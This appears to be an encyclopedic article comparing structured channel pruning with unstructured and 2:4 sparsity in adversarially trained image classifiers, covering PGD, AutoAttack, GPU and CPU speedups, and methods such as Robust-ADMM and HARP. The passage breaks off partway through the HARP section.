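# Structured channel pruning versus unstructured sparsity in adversarially robust models

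## Pruning and adversarial robustness

Pruning removes weights from a trained neural network to reduce the memory or computation it needs. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to classify an image correctly even after someone has altered it slightly to cause an error. Robust pruning aims to achieve both in the same network. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most experiments use either CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights from anywhere in the network, leaving zeros in their place and the network's shape unchanged. Structured channel pruning removes whole channels, the parallel feature maps that pass from one layer to the next, and so produces a smaller ordinary network.

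### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Suppose a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as another valid image, within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, to which the classifier gives a different label. Distance is usually measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Stored pixel values run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted the established values of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which are small enough that the image's true label should stay the same.

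Ordinary training gives no protection at these budgets. The paper's public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, includes one ordinarily trained network for reference. That network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% when an attacker can alter them within the 8/255 budget.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a min-max problem:

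$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the training loss and $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss of a fixed network. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that worst loss is small. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program computes perturbations against the current network, then takes one gradient step on the weights, treating the perturbed images as ordinary training data. By Danskin's theorem, such a step reduces the whole objective when the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds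 for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Their method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. PGD moves each value by a step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any value outside the budget to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step version of the same attack.

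### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. As Croce and colleagues point out, the result is only an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that would cause errors. A poor attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, and a reported robust accuracy means little unless the attack and perturbation budget are also given.

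Croce and Hein identify PGD's fixed step size as one reason it can miss adversarial perturbations. Another is the cross-entropy loss it normally maximizes. When a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

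Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are variants of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. An image counts towards robust accuracy if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models and lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. It remains the accepted standard, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses it to survey 186 robust models.

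Bunzel compared the accuracy of robust models on unmodified images (clean accuracy) with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The gap is smaller for the leading models. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Only two of the 98 robust models on that list are labeled "compressed model".

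### What each pruning pattern deletes

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter has one weight per input channel at each position in a small window, the kernel, and produces one output channel. The layer's weights therefore form a four-dimensional array, which Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) write as filters × channels × height × width in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* A layer with 64 filters, 64 input channels and a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights.

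The table shows the patterns in a much smaller layer, with four filters, four input channels and a kernel with two positions. Half of its 32 weights are deleted. A 1 marks a kept weight and a 0 marks a deleted one. Each pair of digits represents the two kernel positions of one input channel.

| Pattern | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Ways to delete half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 11 01 11 10 | 00 10 00 01 | 10 11 01 00 | 00 11 01 01 | 601,080,390 |
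| 2:4 | 10 01 11 00 | 01 10 00 11 | 10 10 01 01 | 01 00 11 10 | 1,679,616 |
| Column | 10 10 10 01 | 10 10 10 01 | 10 10 10 01 | 10 10 10 01 | 70 |
| Channel | 11 00 11 00 | 11 00 11 00 | 11 00 11 00 | 11 00 11 00 | 6 |
| Filter | 11 11 11 11 | 00 00 00 00 | 11 11 11 11 | 00 00 00 00 | 6 |

Weight pruning, also called unstructured or irregular pruning, may delete any 16 entries, so filters can end up with different numbers of weights. Column pruning deletes the weight at one kernel position in one input channel from every filter in the layer. Channel pruning deletes all of an input channel's weights from every filter. Filter pruning deletes entire filters.

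Ye and colleagues treat channel and filter pruning as one operation, because removing a filter also removes its output channel and makes the next layer's weights for that channel useless. Both layers can then be rewritten as smaller arrays without any zeros. Below, "structured pruning" means this removal of filters or channels. The term excludes column pruning, although that is also regular.

A 2:4 pattern requires at least two zeros in each group of four consecutive weights. *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* (2021) specifies that in convolutions these groups run along the input channels. In the example, every filter therefore keeps two of its four weights at the first kernel position and two of four at the second, and the weights kept can differ between filters. More generally, N:M sparsity allows at most N nonzero weights in every M. The 2:4 case matters most in practice because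 NVIDIA builds graphics processors that can skip its zeros, as *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

The last column of the table counts the possible arrangements under each pattern, which shows how much the pattern restricts the choice of weights to delete. All five rows delete exactly 16 weights, but a method that prunes single weights can choose from about 600 million arrangements, while one that prunes filters can choose from six.

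### Pruning as a search for a mask

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, describe the whole task as a search for a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each of the network's $p$ weights:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0 \le k}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i), \qquad k = \lfloor p\,(1-s) \rfloor$$

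The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the weights and the mask, so a zero in the mask removes the corresponding weight. The number of ones in the mask, $\|m\|_0$, can be at most $k$, which is determined by the chosen sparsity $s$. At 90% sparsity, the mask keeps one weight in ten. Ordinary pruning has the same constraint but measures the loss on unmodified images. Structured pruning also requires all mask entries for the same filter to be equal.

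Under this formulation, every mask that deletes whole filters is also a permitted mask for weight pruning, but most weight masks do not follow filter boundaries. For the same $k$, the best weight mask can therefore never have a higher robust training loss than the best filter mask. This guarantee applies only to loss on the training images, not to robust accuracy on new ones. It also holds the number of kept weights fixed, and two networks with equally many weights need not be equally fast. Moreover, no method finds the best mask, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with the size of the network and gradient descent cannot act directly on zeros and ones. Every practical method therefore approximates, and a good approximation for filters might well beat a bad one for weights.

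The oldest pruning heuristic deletes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, on the assumption that they contribute least. Many robust pruning methods instead give each weight or filter an importance score, adjust the scores by gradient descent on the adversarial loss, and delete the weights or filters with the lowest scores.

Of the 26 robust pruning methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, 15 follow the same three stages. The researcher first trains a large dense network adversarially, then chooses a mask that zeroes selected weights or removes selected channels, and finally fine-tunes the remaining weights, nearly always on adversarial examples again. The other methods search for a sparse network before the main training run or change the mask during training. Some methods repeat pruning and fine-tuning over several rounds, but the comparisons that Piras and colleagues cite found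 negligible differences from a single round.

Most of the training happens after the pruning mask has been learned. In *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) learn a mask for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tune the network for 100. On ImageNet, where adversarial training takes far more compute, they use a faster variant of it and shorten the two stages to 5 and 25 epochs. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) conclude from a review of earlier experiments that a pruned network loses much of its robustness if it is not retrained.

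### Why compression and robustness pull against each other

An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images of different classes, while a robust one has to keep every point within the perturbation budget around each image on the correct side of the boundary. Mądry and colleagues argue that this requires a considerably more complicated boundary and hence a network with more capacity. Pruning reduces capacity, although robustness does not depend on size alone. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies (2024)* reports that a network of 79 million weights beats one of 267 million by about a point under AutoAttack.

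An alternative to pruning is to train a small network adversarially from the start. Ye and colleagues tried this on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their smallest network reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training, but with adversarial training it scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, little better than guessing among ten digits. When they instead started with a network four times as wide and pruned its filters to the same small size during adversarial training, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. The small network evidently had enough capacity for a robust solution that training from scratch did not find. MNIST is an easy dataset, and pruning may not recover as much accuracy on others, but the experiment explains why the usual procedure begins with a large network.

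Ye and colleagues also compared the weights of VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, after ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network had fewer weights at zero. This is a disadvantage for magnitude pruning, which depends on the network having many weights it can do without.

The evidence is mixed. The review by Pavlitska and colleagues includes two studies in which pruning made networks more robust without adversarial training. But neither study used PGD, and an ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy to lose under a strong attack, so these results have little relevance to adversarially trained networks. An early, unpublished experiment in the same review is more relevant because it used a PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10. With fewer than half of its weights removed, the pruned network was slightly more accurate and robust than the original.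 As compression increased, robustness began to fall before clean accuracy did.

A robust network thus seems to have some spare weights, though fewer than an ordinary one, and excessive pruning may reduce its robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Being able to choose which individual weights to remove should therefore matter more in a robust network, but channel pruning gives up most of that freedom to make the network run faster on ordinary hardware. At equal savings, does structured or unstructured pruning preserve more robust accuracy?

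## What each pruning pattern saves in practice

Two pruned networks may match in number of weights, amount of arithmetic or running time, but they rarely match in all three. A single layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel illustrates why. It has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights, which occupy 1,179,648 bytes at 16 bits each. The layer applies every weight once at each position of its output map, so an 8 × 8 map takes 589,824 × 64, or about 37.7 million, multiplications and as many additions. Papers report this arithmetic as FLOPs (floating-point operations).

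A layer's running time depends on its shape and the positions of its zeros, not on the values of its other weights. Speed measurements on ordinary networks therefore also hold for adversarially trained networks with the same layer shapes and zero positions.

### Weights, storage and operations

Each 3 × 3 block of weights connects one input channel to one output channel. Halving the layer's 256 input and 256 output channels therefore leaves 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights, a quarter of the original number, and a quarter of the operations. Removing "50% of channels" throughout a network removes about 75% of its weights. Removing only half of this layer's weights would mean deleting about 29% of its input and output channels, leaving 181 of each.

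| Version of the layer | Weights kept | Storage | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 256 channels | 589,824 | 100% | 100% |
| 181 channels on each side | 294,849 | 50% | 50% |
| 2:4 | 294,912 | 56% | 50% |
| 128 channels on each side | 147,456 | 25% | 25% |
| 81 channels on each side | 59,049 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% of weights zeroed | 58,982 | 20% | 10% |

The storage column differs from the operations column wherever the file has to record which weights survived. The 2:4 format, introduced by Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2021), stores each group of four 16-bit weights as two 16-bit values and two 2-bit positions, which takes 36 bits instead of 64, or 56% of the original size. With 8-bit weights, the share rises to 62.5% because the positions take up a larger part of the total.

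The scattered weights left by unstructured pruning need longer addresses. *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (Tuteja, Götz and colleagues, 2026) packs each surviving weight into 32 bits: 16 for its value, 8 for its input channel (just enough to number 256 channels) and 8 for its place in the kernel. The addresses double the storage per weight, so the example layer takes 20% of its dense storage at 90% sparsity, not 10%, and would save nothing at 50% sparsity.

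Channel pruning also shrinks the feature maps that pass between layers. A layer with half as many output channels writes half as much data, and the next layer reads half as much. A 2:4 or unstructured mask leaves the maps at full size. Map size affects speed because a processor spends time moving data as well as multiplying it.

### Why scattered zeros rarely speed up a GPU

Setting weights to zero saves no time by itself. As PyTorch's *Accelerating Neural Network Training with Semi-Structured (2:4) Sparsity* (2024) explains, ordinary matrix routines still multiply by the zeros. A speedup requires a separate routine that stores only the nonzero weights and skips the zeros.

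A routine that processes only the scattered weights left by unstructured pruning runs inefficiently on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 and works best when the threads in a group perform the same operation on neighbouring data. With scattered weights, a thread must read a weight's position before it can find the matching input, and those inputs may lie far apart in memory. Filters also keep different numbers of weights, so some threads finish early and wait for others.

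Sparsity also removes arithmetic without removing much of the data traffic. Tuteja and colleagues calculated this for a 3 × 3 layer with 32 input and 64 output channels on a large image. The dense layer performs about 96 operations per byte moved, and the 90% sparse layer performs 9.6. An A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2020, needs about 9.75 operations per byte to keep its general-purpose arithmetic units busy. Beyond 90% sparsity, memory bandwidth therefore limits speed, and removing more weights brings diminishing returns. The ratio rises with the number of channels, and by the same formula the 256-channel layer would still perform about 58 operations per byte at 90% sparsity in large batches. For wide layers, irregular access is therefore probably the greater obstacle.

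Dense 3 × 3 convolutions run faster than their operation count suggests because standard libraries compute them with the Winograd algorithm, which in its common form needs about 2.25 times fewer multiplications. A sparse layer cannot use this algorithm to the same effect because it first transforms the kernel, which fills in the zeros. At 90% sparsity, the sparse layer therefore needs only about 4.4 times fewer multiplications than the dense one, rather than ten times fewer.

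Tuteja and colleagues wrote a routine to reduce these costs and timed it against PyTorch's dense convolution. On the A100, it matched the dense convolution's speed at 90% to 92% sparsity for most layer widths and was at most 1.65× faster at 98%. Their idealised model had predicted a 3.7× speedup at 90% for the layer with 64 output channels, but the real routine was no faster than the dense one there. On the Jetson Nano, a small embedded board, the best speedup was 1.52×, again at 98%, and a layer with 32 output channels was slower than its dense version at every sparsity tested.

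Even these gains may overstate the savings in practice, because the tests used random zeros and covered single layers. Both versions also ran on the A100's general-purpose units, which peak at 19.5 trillion operations per second. The chip's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction, reach 312 trillion at 16-bit precision, so a dense 16-bit layer running on them would be much harder to beat.

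A broader benchmark in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It ran published routines for sparse matrix products on an A100, using graph data and pruned weights from ResNet-50 and a transformer. The routines averaged about 2.5% of the chip's peak for dense products at 32-bit precision. If the dense product ran at that peak, a sparse one would have to skip 97.5% of the work to finish in the same time. The actual threshold varies, because dense code also falls short of the peak and the sparse routines' throughput fell further as sparsity rose.

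Central processors (CPUs) handle irregular work better. On a 24-core AMD processor, the pruned weight matrices reached about 20% of peak, which by the same reasoning puts the break-even point near 80% sparsity. Specialised software can do better. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports results for DeepSparse, an engine that skips zeros on ordinary CPUs, running a seven-billion-parameter language model on a 36-core Intel Xeon. Throughput rose from 4.84 for the dense model to 8.79 at 50% sparsity and 15.74 at 80%, a gain of 3.3×. Generating text one token at a time is a favourable case, because the processor spends most of its time fetching weights. A convolutional layer reuses each weight across the whole image, so it gains less from fetching fewer.

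### How sparse tensor cores skip half the products

Software can rewrite a convolution as a product of two matrices. For the example layer, the weight matrix has 256 rows, one per filter, and 2,304 columns, one for each of nine kernel positions in each of 256 input channels. The input matrix has 2,304 rows and one column per output position. Each output value is the sum of 2,304 products.

Suppose four consecutive weights in a row are 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.3, and the matching inputs are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The compressed matrix stores the values 0.7 and −0.3 with their positions, 0 and 3. A sparse tensor core uses the positions to select $a$ and $d$, computes $0.7a - 0.3d$, and skips the other two products. Over the whole row, it computes 1,152 products instead of 2,304.

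The regular pattern makes this efficient. Every group stores exactly two values, so the hardware can calculate where each value lies in memory, and every row takes equally long. *VENOM* (Castro et al., 2023) describes an instruction that multiplies a 16 × 32 block of weights, stored as 16 × 16, by a dense 32 × 8 block of inputs. Skipping half of the multiplications doubles the A100's 16-bit peak from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second, counting the skipped ones.

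This fixed pattern has limits. The format always stores two values per group, so a third zero in a group adds no speed. Only one of the two matrices being multiplied can be sparse. NVIDIA's libraries also require matrix dimensions to be multiples of 16 at 16-bit precision, so a first layer with three colour channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, which has 27 columns, stays dense.

The supported pattern varies with the number format. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists 2:4 for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers but 4:8 for 4-bit ones. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's latest generation, the 4-bit version must keep or delete weights in adjacent pairs. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) confirmed this by testing. The pairing leaves six possible arrangements for each group of eight weights, compared with 36 under ordinary 2:4.

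### Why the twofold gain shrinks

2:4 sparsity comes close to doubling speed only when the matrices being multiplied are large. Small ones leave part of the chip idle, and fixed overhead, such as the time to start the routine, does not shrink. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports 8-bit timings for the layers of a one-billion-parameter language model on an A100, where 2:4 ran 1.16 times as fast as the dense version with 64 inputs processed together and 2.0 times as fast with 8,192. In a convolution, the number of output positions corresponds to the number of inputs. An 8 × 8 map has 64 positions for one image and 8,192 for a batch of 128, so the gain for the same pruned network may depend heavily on batch size.

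Speeding up matrix products does not speed up the rest of the network. If matrix products take 60% of the running time and become 1.6 times as fast, the whole network becomes only $1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.6) \approx 1.29$ times as fast. In PyTorch's measurements, the time for one large product on an A100 fell from 538 to 387 microseconds, a factor of 1.39, but inference with a complete image-segmentation model gained only 10%.

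*Beyond 2:4* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements that put the speedup of most 2:4 networks between 1.1× and 1.3×, and its own test of DeiT-base, a transformer for image classification, gave 1.15×. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) reports a slowdown for the same architecture, to 0.8 times the dense throughput on an A100 and 0.5 times on the newer H100. It suggests that existing routines suit the layers of large language models better than those of vision transformers. The two tests disagree on whether 2:4 helps at all, even though both used GPUs with the required hardware, so the software matters as much as the chip. *Realizable N:M Sparse Transformer Inference via Search-Kernel Co-Design* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between saved arithmetic and saved time to irregular execution and scheduling.

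Newer GPUs have not closed that gap. Qin timed the large matrix products of an eight-billion-parameter language model on three of them, and took the median over layer sizes and input lengths:

| GPU | 2:4 against dense, both 16-bit | 2:4 against dense, both 8-bit | 16-bit 2:4 against 8-bit dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 1.63× | 1.65× | 0.89× |
| H100 | 1.44× | 1.42× | 0.74× |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | 1.43× | 1.33× | 0.84× |

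The last column compares 2:4 with a simpler way to save time, keeping every weight but storing it in 8 bits. The dense 8-bit layer was faster on all three GPUs. It is also smaller, because a 2:4 layer with 16-bit values takes nine bits per original weight. A 2:4 pattern is therefore useful mainly when the network already runs at the lowest precision the hardware supports.

Under those conditions, the gain can carry over to a complete model. Qin ran a language model on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used serving program. At 8 bits, the 2:4 model processed prompts 27% faster than the dense one, but at 16 bits it was slightly slower. In 2026, vLLM's maintainers removed support for 2:4 because few people used it.

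The same hardware can support greater sparsity if some of the pruning is coarser. The V:N:M format of Castro and colleagues deletes whole columns within a block of rows, then applies 2:4 sparsity to the remaining columns. With blocks of 64 rows and eight columns, this removes 75% of the weights, as many as halving both the input and output channels. Zhao and colleagues measured a 1.7× speedup for DeiT-base in this format.

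### N:M patterns on a CPU

Ordinary CPUs have no equivalent of sparse tensor cores. Software must treat an N:M layer as either unstructured or dense, so the pattern mostly saves memory. In *Efficient Column-Wise N:M Pruning on RISC-V CPU*, Chu, Hong and Wu (2025) timed the convolutional layers of ResNet-50 on a small eight-core board. At 50% sparsity, conventional N:M layers were up to 5.4 times slower than dense ones. Their routine for this pattern scattered partial results across memory and had to reload them, so another routine might have been faster.

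Their remedy was to make all filters in a small bundle keep weights in the same columns, so the processor can load an input once and use it for every filter in the bundle. Layers pruned this way ran 1.5 times as fast as dense ones on average. ResNet-50's clean ImageNet accuracy was 76.1% for the dense network, 76.0% with ordinary 2:4 pruning, and 75.4% with the column-wise version.

Pruning explains little of the much larger whole-network speedups reported in the same paper. ResNet-18's running time fell from 649 to 201 milliseconds at only 25% sparsity. Raising sparsity to 75% removed two thirds of the remaining arithmetic in the pruned layers but cut the time only to 165 milliseconds. The dense baseline also used a different memory layout from the pruned networks, and Chu and colleagues found that the pruned networks' layout alone made dense networks up to 1.8 times as fast. A reported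 speedup can be attributed to sparsity only if the dense baseline is equally well tuned.

### Channel pruning and the latency staircase

Channel pruning needs no special routines. Deleting 128 of a layer's 512 filters, as in an example by Tasou and colleagues, leaves an ordinary layer with 384 filters that runs in standard software on any processor. However, its running time does not fall in proportion to the number of operations.

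GPUs divide a layer's work into blocks of fixed size, and a partly filled block can take as long as a full one, so removing channels reduces running time in steps. *Performance Aware Convolutional Neural Network Channel Pruning for Embedded GPUs* (2020) found that removing channels from one layer of ResNet-50 made no difference to its speed until 96 were left, when the layer became 1.3 times as fast. With a different software library, the time jumped up and down between three levels as the number of channels changed, and the slowest level took up to 1.9 times as long as the fastest. *Towards Latency-aware DNN Optimization with GPU Runtime Analysis and Tail Effect Elimination* (2020) found such steps in every convolutional layer it profiled in a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

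The exact number of channels therefore matters. Keeping 181 channels halves the weights of the example layer, but if the hardware works in blocks of 64, a layer with 192 channels would run about as fast and keep 56% of the weights. The channel counts at which runtime jumps differ between layers and devices, so they have to be measured.

### Three ways to match compression

The first way to compare the patterns is to match the number of weights, as the mask formulation by Piras and colleagues does by fixing how many survive. This is simple and doesn't depend on hardware, but it leaves out the storage needed to record the weights' positions. At 90% sparsity, the example layer keeps 58,982 scattered weights, which with their positions take up 20% of the dense layer's storage. In about the same storage, a channel-pruned layer with 114 input and 114 output channels could hold 116,964 weights,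 about twice as many.

Matching FLOPs gives more importance to layers with large feature maps. Consider a 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and a 32 × 32 map. It has 36,864 weights, a sixteenth as many as the example layer with its 8 × 8 map, but it uses each weight at 16 times as many positions and so performs exactly as many operations. Now prune the two layers together in two ways:

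| | Weights deleted, 64-channel layer | Weights deleted, 256-channel layer | Weights left overall | Operations left overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | none | 75% | 29% | 62.5% |
| Plan B | 75% | 50% | 49% | 37.5% |

Plan A gives a smaller network and plan B needs less arithmetic, so which counts as more compressed depends on the measure. Fully connected layers can widen the difference because they often hold more weights than convolutional layers but perform far fewer operations, as *Network Automatic Pruning* (2021) points out.

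Comparing networks at the same measured latency, the time a network takes on a particular device, can reverse the order again. *HALP* (2021) compares two channel-pruned versions of ResNet-50 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. One method chose which channels to remove to reduce FLOPs, and the other to reduce measured latency.

| Channels chosen to reduce | Clean accuracy | Billions of FLOPs | Images per second |
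|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 74.84% | 0.962 | 2,202 |
| Latency | 74.92% | 1.210 | 2,396 |

The network with 26% more operations ran 9% faster, partly because of the staircase and partly because early layers, which have fewer channels and larger maps, take more time per operation than later ones. *Structural Pruning via Latency-Saliency Knapsack* (2022), a later version of the same work, varies the width of a single ResNet-50 layer and confirms that time does not change evenly with FLOPs.

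The choice between matching weights and matching latency matters even more when the patterns differ. At equal weights, a 2:4 version of the example layer is compared with a channel-pruned layer of 181 channels. At equal latency, the size of the channel-pruned layer depends on the 2:4 speedup. If 2:4 doubled the speed, that layer would still have 181 channels, assuming that dense running time is proportional to the operation count. At a speedup of 1.3×, it could keep 225 channels and 77% of its weights. A channel-pruned network that loses accuracy when half of its weights are removed may lose much less at that size, so 2:4 could be more accurate than channel pruning at equal weights but less accurate at equal latency.

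The difference between matching latency and matching weights is even larger for unstructured pruning on a GPU. At 90% sparsity, Tuteja and colleagues' routine was about as fast as the dense layer, so the fair comparison is with a layer that has nearly all 256 channels at equal latency, but only 81 at equal weights. On a CPU with suitable software, the unstructured network would be faster, so the layer matched to it on latency would be smaller. Matching latency is therefore most relevant for a particular deployment, but the ranking may not hold on another device, with another batch size or after a software update.

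## How one method can remove either weights or channels

When two teams prune the same network with different patterns, their results differ for many reasons besides the pattern. One team may have trained for longer, used a stronger attack during training, or started from a better dense network. A method that can prune either weights or channels avoids most of these differences, because the same code, data and training schedule produce both networks. Such methods come closest to isolating the effect of the pattern, although each also changes something else when it switches between weights and channels.

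He and Chen (2026) write both modes as one formula in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*. Their goal is robustness to realistic changes such as lighting or facial expression, not to adversarial perturbations, but the notation fits both. A mask $c$ has one entry for each unit that the method may delete, and an operator $T$ copies that entry to every weight in the unit, so the pruned network has weights $\theta \odot T(c)$. A unit is a single weight in weight mode, where $T$ changes nothing, and a whole channel in channel mode. For a 3 × 3 layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, weight mode involves 589,824 decisions and channel mode only 256, each covering 2,304 weights.

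### Robust-ADMM: one training loop, three projections

Later papers call the method of Ye and colleagues Robust-ADMM, after the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a constrained problem into two easier ones. Gradient descent can lower the adversarial loss but cannot enforce a limit on the number of nonzero weights. ADMM therefore keeps two copies of each layer $i$. The copy $\theta_i$ follows the loss and need not contain any zeros, while the copy $z_i$ always respects the limit. A third array, $u_i$, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

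1. Train $\theta$ on adversarial examples, with an added term that pulls it towards $z$:
$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|^2$$
2. Replace $z_i$ with the permitted array nearest to $\theta_i + u_i$.
3. Add $\theta_i - z_i$ to $u_i$, so that the pull grows for any weight that keeps resisting it.

Only the second step, the projection, depends on the pattern. A permitted array has at most a fixed number of nonzero weights in irregular mode, nonzero columns in column mode, or nonzero filters in filter mode. Setting entries to zero moves the array by a squared distance equal to the sum of their squares. To find the nearest permitted array, the projection therefore keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes, or the columns or filters with the largest sums of squares, and sets the rest to zero.

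Take a layer with two filters of four weights each, and suppose half of the weights must go. At the start, when $u$ is zero, the three projections give:

| Pattern | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | – |
| Irregular | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.15 |
| Column | 0.9, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.27 |
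| Filter | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.66 |

Filter mode keeps three small weights because they share a filter with a large one, and it deletes four medium-sized weights. It also leaves the network further from its target, so the pull toward that target in the next training step is stronger and competes more with the adversarial loss.

Pruning gradually gives the remaining weights time to adjust. When Ye and colleagues instead cut channels from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in one step, without retraining, nearly all the resulting networks fell to 10% accuracy, chance level on CIFAR-10.

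Robust-ADMM prunes every layer by the same ratio. In *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*, Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020) criticize ADMM for requiring layer ratios in advance, because good ratios are hard to know before training. They also note that ADMM does not guarantee the target ratio, so a final round of hard pruning must delete the weights marked for removal that have not reached zero. But equal ratios help when comparing weight pruning with channel pruning, because neither can gain an advantage from a better distribution of deletions across layers.

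Kundu and colleagues' own method, DNR, can also remove either weights or channels, but it lets each layer's pruning ratio change. It keeps the network sparse throughout training. After each epoch, it deletes the smallest weights, or the input channels with the smallest norms, and restores others. A deleted channel contains only zeros, so DNR can't use its norm to decide whether to restore it. Instead, DNR restores the channels whose momentum, a running average of past gradients, has the largest norm.

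### HARP: learned scores and learned layer rates

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) ranks weights by learned importance scores instead of magnitudes. It freezes the weights of an adversarially trained network, trains a score $q_j$ for each weight $\theta_j$, and runs the network with only the top-scoring weights.

Training the scores needs a workaround, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, and the true gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator simply ignores the thresholding step when computing gradients. With $\hat\theta = \theta \odot m$ for the masked weights, the gradient becomes

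$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_j} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat\theta_j}\,\theta_j$$

Deleted weights also receive this gradient, so a weight can return if its score rises far enough. The search works well only with good initial scores. Sehwag and colleagues set each initial score in proportion to the pretrained weight. When they used random initial scores instead, their VGG-16 was less robust than one pruned by magnitude at 90% and 95% sparsity.

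HYDRA removes the same share of every layer. HARP, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, learns the shares along with the scores. Each layer $l$ has one extra trainable number $r_l$, which sets the share $a_l$ that the layer keeps:

$$a_l = (1-a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_l) + a_{\min}$$

The floor $a_{\min}$ is a tenth of the target share $a_t$ for the whole network, and it prevents HARP from deleting a layer entirely. At a target of 99% sparsity, no layer can lose more than 99.9% of its weights. HARP turns scores into a mask by a percentile threshold:

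$$m_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ q_j > P\big(1-a_l,\; q^{(l)}\big), \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

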